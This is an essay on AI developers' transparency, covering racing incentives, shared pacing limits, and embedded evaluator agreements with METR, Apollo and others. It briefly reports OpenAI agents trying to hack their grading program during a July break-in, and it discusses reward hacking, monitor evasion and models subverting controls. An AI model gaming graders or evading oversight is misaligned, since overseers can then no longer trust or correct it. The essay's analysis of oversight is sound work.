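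Lee could correct the impression because METR had published the interval as well as the estimate. If METR had kept both private, readers would have gone on guessing from worse evidence. Withholding figures also causes misreadings. TheZvi observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models made this reading untenable.

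### Whether rivals race harder

The objections so far are mostly about which details to publish and how. A more basic worry is that news of progress, however well a company presents it, makes competitors hurry and take fewer precautions.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between kinds of openness. He thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was plausibly good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. Tighter competition would make it more likely that a developer could not win the race while using any safety method that slowed it down or reduced its AI's performance.

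In this argument, openness does harm by shrinking the leader's lead over everyone else. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and needs four months to make its system safe. It can do the work and still finish first. If openness cuts the lead to two months, the leader would lose the race by doing the same work, even if nobody develops AI faster. Bostrom says only that openness about capabilities "possibly" has this effect. That qualification is important because most current proposals concern test results and incidents, and few would open up code.

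In 2026 the leading companies slowed down despite close competition, but only for weeks. OpenAI paused training on Astra for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express, and its largest planned training run reportedly stayed on hold for longer. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Competition therefore leaves some room for caution, though much less than the four months in the example. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI also changed its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

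Under that rule, news that a rival had dropped a safeguard could lead OpenAI to drop its own. But a company that cannot see what its rivals are doing may assume the worst and loosen its safeguards because of a rumour.

#### Christiano's estimate

Christiano argued in 2023 for sharing information about capabilities, though he accepted that doing so would speed up AI somewhat. His "wild guess" was that the benefits would be 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration.

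He expected the benefits to come from fewer bad surprises. Developers who underestimate their systems spend too little on security. Even cautious developers may wrongly believe that a model can't distinguish a test from real use. Governments react mainly to what AI can do, so they react late if they don't know its capabilities. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

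However, he expected the acceleration to be small and partly offset by slower progress later. The people pushing hardest for progress already know what models can do, so published information mostly educates everyone else. Early investment also uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. For improvements to AI agents, he guessed that moving progress forward by one day now would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

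Later days are also worth more, because researchers will have powerful systems to study and governments will be paying attention. If r is the share of a day that comes back, and v is the value of a later day relative to one now, the net effect of losing a day now is

rv − 1

Christiano guessed that v was about 2, and in many cases much more. With v = 2, speeding up by a day has no net effect if r = 0.5, gains 0.8 days if r = 0.9, and loses a full day if r = 0.

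Parts of this case are weaker now. It depends on acceleration happening early, when investment in agents is low and time is less valuable. By late 2026 developers were investing heavily in agents, and the later period that Christiano wanted to save time for had arguably begun. A day lost now may be one of the valuable ones, and little of it is likely to be regained. He also thought that agents built from language models were unusually safe, and that they might reach human-level usefulness before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which an AI pursues its score by unintended means. But during July's break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the program that graded them.

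Christiano's argument about surprise has held up better. TheZvi noted in November that METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research substantially. If specialists who study this full time could be that wrong, governments and the public probably still have a lot to gain from accurate figures. This supports Christiano's conclusion about results, although his multiple of 5 to 10 should be discounted more for acceleration than he discounted it in 2023.

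#### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Daniel Kokotajlo once largely agreed with the defenders of secrecy. He feared that openness would produce an intense race, won by whoever cut corners on safety or used AI most aggressively to seize power. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, he gives several reasons for changing his mind.

He came to believe that rivals were already racing about as fast as they could, so an announcement couldn't make them go much faster. In his view, only coordination could slow the race seriously, and secrecy doesn't help companies coordinate. He also decided that he had been choosing between extremes, since a company can disclose a great deal without sharing its model weights. He had assumed that the best protection against a bad actor was for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse that much power.

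Kokotajlo's claim about the race is about how hard rivals try, but a rival's speed also depends on knowing what to do. A company that is already spending all the money it can raise will still go faster if somebody shows it a better method. China's intelligence services may already know what American companies are doing, but American companies probably don't spy on each other nearly as well, so they would learn more from public disclosure. A disclosure rule might also hurt the most careful developers most, because a company that guards its secrets well has more to lose, and good security may go together with caution in other things.

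Events since the summer support his picture of rivals racing as fast as they can, though more for governments than for companies. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Donald Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, described the call as an attempt to curb China's AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports both reactions and concludes that the slowdown won't happen. Neither government needed to see anyone's internal test scores to want to win. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX all backed Amodei.

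A company's success in the market also pushes rivals to move faster, whatever it discloses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but defends it because a leader can also pull others towards better safety practices. TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic does both, but that its safety practices are not good enough to justify the acceleration. If rivals respond to products and revenue, a company that releases strong models but hides its internal results removes only part of the incentive to hurry.

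### Letting rivals use internal models

A 2026 proposal is meant to weaken the race through openness. Under *internal model transparency*, a company that deployed a model internally would also have to let researchers at rival companies use it. The researchers would not get the model's weights or learn how it was made.

Companies want to automate AI research partly because it gives them better research tools than their competitors have. They already guard those tools. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5.

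The proposal explains the effect with school grades. Google DeepMind concentrates on science, and its Gemini gets an A in scientific research but a B− in coding. Anthropic's Claude gets an A− in coding, and Anthropic uses it to build another Claude that gets an A+ in scientific research. A company that neglects automation therefore loses even in the field it specialised in. If DeepMind could also use the Claude that codes well, it could spend its own money on better scientific data and build the stronger science model.

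To illustrate the incentive, suppose the quality of a company's next science model equals the quality of its data multiplied by the power of its coding tool. Suppose also that DeepMind rates 1.2 on both, while Anthropic rates 1.0 on data and 2.0 on its tool.

| Situation | DeepMind | Anthropic | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own tool | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 | 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.0 | Anthropic, by 0.56 |
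| Both use Claude | 1.2 × 2.0 = 2.4 | 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.0 | DeepMind, by 0.4 |
| Both use Claude, and Anthropic raises its power to 3.0 | 1.2 × 3.0 = 3.6 | 1.0 × 3.0 = 3.0 | DeepMind, by 0.6 |
| Both use Claude at 2.0, and Anthropic raises its data to 1.3 | 1.2 × 2.0 = 2.4 | 1.3 × 2.0 = 2.6 | Anthropic, by 0.2 |

Once Anthropic and DeepMind both use Claude, improving it puts Anthropic further behind, because DeepMind has better data to use it on. Anthropic would do better to spend the money on data. If every company reasons this way, each will leave the automation of research to others, and progress will slow even without a legal limit on speed.

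The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that companies automate research to beat each other. But coding models also bring in a lot of revenue, so developers would keep improving them even if rivals could use them for research. In the third row, Anthropic's own science model still rises from 2.0 to 3.0, and a company that cared more about what it could build than about its rank would accept that outcome.

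Rivals must also get the real model at a price they can afford. Its owner could offer only a weakened version, or charge so much that hardly anyone used it. And the model must be as useful to rivals as to its maker, which is doubtful. DeepMind's researchers, for example, would have to send their code to a competitor's servers to use Claude, and they might not have enough computing power to use Claude as heavily as Anthropic does.

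Even if all this holds, the rule would probably speed up AI at first. In the table, the two companies' combined score rises from 3.44 when they use their own tools to 4.4 when they share. Companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race, and a slowdown is harder to agree on with more participants. Bostrom's worry applies fully, since the rule would deliberately shrink the leader's margin. Rivals could also copy the shared model's abilities through distillation.

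The proposal has benefits apart from its effect on speed. No single company could easily pull far ahead, and safety teams at other developers could have examined the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in July's break-in. Compliance is also much simpler to check than under total research transparency, because an inspector needs to confirm only that rivals can use the same model as the company's own staff. A law covering only American companies could impose the requirement, but Chinese developers would then be free to automate research while the United States gave up some of its lead. As a way to slow AI down, though, the proposal depends too much on why companies want better coding models, since they obviously also want them for the revenue.

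### Why a slowdown needs shared measurements

A company may be willing to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same, so it needs some way to know what they are doing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, describes this problem. OpenAI increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The company wrote that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

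In a simple game-theory model, suppose a company assigns a value of 4 to both companies slowing down, 3 to racing while its rival slows down, 2 to both racing, and 0 to slowing down alone. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, the expected value of slowing down is 4p, and the expected value of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. It should slow down only if p is greater than two thirds. Two companies that each put the chance at 50% will both race, although both would prefer a joint slowdown. Measurements that show each company that the other is slowing down can raise p above two thirds.

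Now suppose the winner would gain so much that racing against a rival that has slowed is worth 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from slowing, whatever p is. Better information can't help in this case, and an agreement needs a penalty for breaking it.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a model of the race between two developers, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model takes into account the gap in capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one outcome, both sides would prefer to pause but neither trusts the other to do so. In another, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips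 does not have the same effect.

The kind of information a company discloses therefore matters as much as the amount. A figure showing how close it is to a huge prize can encourage others to race, while evidence that its AI has escaped control gives them a reason to slow down.

#### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps towards a slower pace. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies.

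The later steps are harder because a common ceiling, unlike publishing one's own figures, requires an agreement between companies. Competitors that agree to limit how fast they improve their products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the government to grant a waiver. Altman was less worried, and said in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that companies should not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before giving the public confidence that they were acting responsibly.

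Amodei pointed to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their numbers of missiles, as a precedent for a speed limit between countries. The New Indian Express objected that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. A data centre training a better AI looks the same as one answering questions. The newspaper also recalled that the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. By the same logic, countries could agree to limit AI progress only if they had monitors inside the companies or figures they could trust.

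#### OpenAI's common limits

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit, measured mainly by pretraining loss, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. He suggested, for example, that they might first need a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their chains of thought. Altman and Brockman extended this to a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits would move as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

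A common limit needs a measure that is comparable across companies, and pretraining loss is not yet comparable because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the first appears better. Dividing the total by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, 0.2. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested a measure of this kind. Microsoft could give a directly comparable figure of 0.819 only because it splits text as OpenAI does and had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

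Pachocki himself listed other weaknesses. The loss does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will mean larger gains in intelligence. The measure also misses whatever a model learns after pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, focused on that last problem in his reply of 4 December, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its later model o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of capabilities (149 against 137). A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where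 badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score.

He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models' capabilities and of their ability to evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up research. Companies would also host embedded evaluators and wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, so a training-compute limit at that level would also have missed most of them.

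His objections count against relying on a single number, but not against shared measurement. They also show why companies need to publish more than one figure, since outsiders needed both the losses and the capability scores to see that GPT-4.5 and o3 come out in the wrong order. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is more pessimistic. He argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

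OpenAI's proposal also leaves questions open that better measurement cannot settle. Diario TI noted that the essay did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Amodei, who had published his second essay a few hours earlier, wanted a law to settle such questions and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. OpenAI's voluntary limits could work if the main obstacle is that developers don't trust each other, but only something like Amodei's law would work if they value winning alone more than a shared slowdown.

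### What would show who is right about racing

The two sides predict different responses to a disclosure. If news of progress makes rivals race harder, they should bring releases forward, start larger training runs or shorten their safety tests soon after a competitor publishes strong results. If rivals are already going as fast as they can, their plans should hardly change.

OpenAI's disclosure of 22 November is an early test of whether openness speeds up the race. In the next two weeks, the visible responses were further disclosures by Microsoft and Anthropic and a new proposal for legal limits. That is mildly encouraging for supporters of openness. But companies plan training runs months ahead, so a decision to speed up would not show yet, and some of the evidence would not be public.

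Several other observations would help:

- How long rivals take to match a capability. If they catch up with hidden capabilities as quickly as with announced ones, announcements do little harm. If they catch up much faster when a company has also published its method, McCandlish is right about roadmaps.
- Whether pauses get shorter when a company learns that a competitor is close behind. Bostrom's argument predicts that they will.
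- Whether OpenAI ever uses its rule about relaxing safeguards, and whether it does so because of something a rival disclosed or because of a rumour.
- How Chinese developers respond to evidence of danger. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If the Leuven model is right, a serious report should do more to slow a follower than another restriction on chips.

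All of these comparisons have the same weakness, which is that companies choose when to disclose and may do it when they are making fast progress. Their rivals may then be speeding up for the same reasons, such as better AI tools, and would have done so without the announcement. A law that made every developer publish on a fixed date would give a cleaner test, because developers would not choose the timing.

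## The case for telling only regulators and chosen evaluators

Most arguments for secrecy are about competitors and attackers. A government official, or an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, would have little reason to copy a training method or get around a filter. Supporters of tiered disclosure therefore want developers to adjust the amount of detail to the reader.

Sixteen AI companies accepted this principle in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. They promised to be open with the public except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors" such as their home governments (Belfield 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*).

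Private disclosure can bring out information that public disclosure would not. A developer that would never publish the transcripts of a failed safety test might show them to an evaluator. Confidentiality may also give developers less reason to avoid looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work on compliance reviews, which suggests that developers resist scrutiny less when the reviewers keep the results private.

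One or two capable outsiders can also find a lot. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. In October 2026, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, after one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks there. Both exercises found problems without the 10,000 outside researchers that Kokotajlo asks for, though nobody knows what that many researchers would have found.

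### What to disclose, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues give the most detailed version of this position. They sort information about internal deployment into four categories, and for most of the risks they identify, they propose sharing the information with fewer people.

| Category | Example disclosures | Main risks | What the public gets | What evaluators and regulators get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
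| Capabilities | Scores on benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; how internal models differ from released ones, for instance in hacking | Competitors learn about research strategy or a new training run, and may race harder | Summaries, and some details after a short delay | Full details, in confidence |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to the training process an expert reviews | Competitors learn about valuable ways of working; critics notice weak oversight | A broad description of the tasks | Where in the training process the models work, and how independently |
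| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards exist; how the company has tested them; scores on tests for misalignment | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to get around the safeguards | A general or redacted account | Sensitive documents, through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who can use the models; how staff report incidents | The company looks badly run, or avoids examining itself | A summary of the rules | Details of staff access and of audits |

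Among safety mitigations, the framework distinguishes practices that shape how a model behaves from safeguards that catch violations. A company can usually describe those practices publicly without helping attackers, but describing a particular safeguard is more dangerous.

The case for privacy is weaker when the findings are about governance. Attackers gain nothing from learning that a company has no protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure mainly harms the company's reputation. Charnock and colleagues accept that a private report cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate, and they think companies benefit from discovering weaknesses early. They would still let reviewers keep such findings confidential to encourage cooperation. That may produce franker reviews, but it also removes the public pressure that might get the problem fixed.

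For companies unwilling to answer every question, the framework gives priority to four:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for in its models, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

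Charnock and colleagues would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Without the second condition, that whole period could fall between two reports. They also propose longer reports when capabilities or risks have grown a lot since the last one, so a quarter with little change would need little more than a confirmation.

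Reporting still relies on developers to describe themselves accurately. Charnock and colleagues admit that a company could understate its risks if nobody can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record could later be used against the company. The record deters companies only if somebody eventually learns the truth, so reporting to a regulator does not replace evaluators with their own access.

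### One figure for three audiences

One item in the framework is the share of internal computing that goes to internal models. It covers inference, which means running models rather than training them:

share = computing used to run internal models inside the company ÷ computing used to run all models inside the company

The company would average this over the month before the report. A rising share can indicate how fast a developer is automating its research. The share also helps outsiders estimate what the internal models can do, since a model that uses more computing power while it works can perform far better than its training alone would suggest.

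The unit makes a big difference. The framework allows computing operations, hours of chip time or tokens. Suppose internal models produce 40% of the tokens, and each of their tokens takes three times as much chip time as one from a released model. Measured in chip time, the share is

(0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

A company could truthfully report either 40% or 67%. It would also have to decide how to count a released model that its researchers use in their own work.

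In this hypothetical case, each audience would get something different:

- The public would read that about two thirds of the chip time for internal AI use went to unreleased models, up from perhaps half in the previous quarter. The company would not publish the total.
- An evaluator would see the hours of chip time behind that figure, under a confidentiality agreement, and could ask which models and tasks accounted for the rise. With access to the company's records, the evaluator could check the answer.
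- A regulator would receive the hours in a non-public report. If every developer had to use the same unit, the regulator could compare them and notice when one suddenly moved its computing to internal work.

Charnock and colleagues want to keep the raw hours private partly because competitors who saw a sharp rise might hurry to automate their own research. But a summary can hide the most important information. For example, the share of OpenAI's computing devoted to internal coding rose a hundredfold, which could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%. In the second case, AI coding would be using half the company's computing. An evaluator who saw the underlying figures would know which was closer to the truth.

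### METR's terms with four companies

In June 2025, METR's note *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* set out its views on the information outsiders need. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 showed what four companies would agree to in practice.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and METR then wrote a public report that the companies could not veto. METR considered this an improvement, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluations for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits in response.

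The companies had other ways to limit what the public learned. Any of them could leave for any reason before approving its information, and METR would not announce that it had left. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, and the two with the worst private reports leave after reading them. The public would see a report on the other eight and would not know that any had left.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It judged that the report noted every cut important to those conclusions, but acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been cut without a note. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement about what was important.

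METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a customer or a legislator might want them. METR stands by its conclusions and says future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

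### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

The next arrangements put evaluators inside a developer for longer. On 12 September 2026, after a similar pledge from Anthropic, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would host independent evaluators with "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later the company published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gave it time to fix problems before publication.

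On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce develops ways to examine AI systems, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they work. OpenAI linked the agreements to its promise of independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms, which TheZvi quotes at length, vary a good deal.

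| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including copies saved during training; relevant code, data and records; approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Saved copies of the model and records of its behaviour from that run | Findings, after redaction |
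| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected released and unreleased models; the tests and their results; safety case documents; researchers | Findings, but no results about models that exist only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

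Apollo has a team of six for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it with a second of about eight weeks in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

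Apollo's agreement contains the clearest rules on redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information from a report, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". It is stronger than the arrangement in METR's May report, which did not mention most cuts.

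OpenAI can also refuse to show Apollo information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Again, it can't refuse merely because the information looks bad. The three permitted grounds are reasonable but broad, since most of what a developer knows about how it trains a model is intellectual property.

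Under another rule, Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test, and Apollo finds no document that proves it. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but readers would learn only that something was missing, not that the team may have skipped a test.

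### Whether this is employee-like access

Unlike ordinary OpenAI researchers, the assessors mostly cannot ask OpenAI staff for help, read internal discussions or follow a problem from one team to another. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four could talk to employees at all, which matters because employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked.

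The limits on scope may be even more important than the limits on conversation. One of the claims that Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. A single counterexample would disprove this, but supporting it requires looking at a great deal of activity. Suppose a model makes such an attempt in one session out of 10,000, and Apollo examines 5,000 sessions at random. The chance that it sees no attempt is

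(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61%

Apollo would probably find nothing even though the claim was false. If OpenAI chose the sessions, or the model and the period they came from, Apollo could not even calculate how likely that was. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

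TheZvi noticed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the primary job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomed the agreements as a voluntary first step by OpenAI.

Two former OpenAI employees were harsher. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called the September pledge an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. OpenAI had dismissed both men, so they may not be neutral, but the published terms support their main point. The dismissals, ostensibly over how staff shared information with outside safety researchers, could also make approved employees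 careful about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they already see some of the company's most sensitive models and tools. These are fair reasons to start with a pilot, but a six-week project with selected documents does not give assessors access like an employee's, and OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise.

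Anthropic has come closer on access. In October it let METR staff work inside the company with employee-level access, but it later heavily cut what METR could publish. An agreement therefore needs separate terms for what evaluators can see and what they can publish. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is fairly good on publication but restrictive on access.

### Dependence on the developer

An evaluator who criticises a company may not be invited back. Evaluators need a company's cooperation to study its internal models, and the company does not need any particular evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments that METR carried out, with no company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Such assessments are possible when anyone can download a model's weights, but not when a company keeps the model to itself.

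Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say over so much of it or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The objection still applies, especially to Goodfire, whose work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report that TheZvi relays, though Goodfire turned the offer down.

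Tiered disclosure can include safeguards that reduce this dependence without making everything public. METR refuses to take payment, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. A company also has some reason to tolerate criticism, because a friendly evaluator is less useful to it if outsiders stop believing the results. This incentive is stronger when an evaluator can announce that access was inadequate or that a company withdrew. The silent exit in METR's spring exercise removed that pressure.

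A regulator with the power to demand documents would depend much less on companies' goodwill, and it could also require them to accept evaluators they had not picked. The voluntary agreements of 2026 include neither power.

### Too few assessors

Even a completely independent evaluator can read only so much. After Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He said Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors counts against the arrangement, since large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He added that evaluators with employee-level access would have as much to read as an employee does.

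The investigation of July's break-in at Hugging Face gives this objection some support. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work often missed key details or was overconfident.

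Developers also often use the same few evaluators. METR took part in the four-company report, works inside Anthropic, reviews Anthropic's risk reports and is assessing OpenAI. If its methods have a blind spot, every company it examines may benefit from the same mistake.

More money will help, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. OpenAI's use of four organisations with different methods is also better than relying on one. But training more evaluators takes time, and every additional person with access could leak information. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

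Some technical methods could reduce how much developers and evaluators must trust each other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the auditing group AVERI tested Google's Gemini with questions Google could not see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the test ran inside a protected part of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Such a test lets more outsiders check a model without seeing its secrets, but it cannot replace interviews or a search through incident records.

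### What the public has to take on trust

The public may also learn little from a private evaluation. In AVERI's trial, Google received a confidential report, and neither side published a safety score for Gemini. The trial may have helped Google improve its model, but it gave outsiders no new evidence about whether the model was safe.

Tiered disclosure partly addresses Kokotajlo's worry about a small group deciding for everyone, because it makes the group larger and adds people whose careers do not depend on the company. But it does not let a university researcher challenge an evaluator's reasoning, or let a voter see why one official trusted a company and another did not. Financial audits require similar trust, but auditors work to common standards and can face legal penalties for negligence, while AI evaluators are still negotiating their standards with the companies they assess.

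The best reply is that an evaluator could keep the details of a safeguard private and still publish whether it worked, how much evidence the company withheld and how confident the evaluation team is. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows much of this, but Transluce's does not allow it for models that exist only inside OpenAI, which outsiders have no other way to check.

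## What outsiders can conclude from partly disclosed evidence

METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best test so far of whether people learn anything from partial disclosure. METR saw far more than outsiders normally do and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic cut most of the supporting evidence, partly to avoid helping competitors, so readers learned METR's conclusions but much less about its reasons for them.

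### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, Anthropic also shared its forecasts for future models and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR used most of its free tokens to analyse the data.

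*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and never tried them. Its figures for those models therefore come from tests that Anthropic ran. METR could ask Anthropic's researchers what the figures meant, but it could not repeat the tests.

It also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders usually date progress by releases, which can mislead them. If a company kept each new model to itself for four months instead of one, a graph of release dates would show a slowdown even if research had not slowed. A model the company never released would be missing from the graph.

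Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR could also tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether a finding depended heavily on them. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though METR could not explain some of the cuts clearly without revealing what they hid. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the cuts also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

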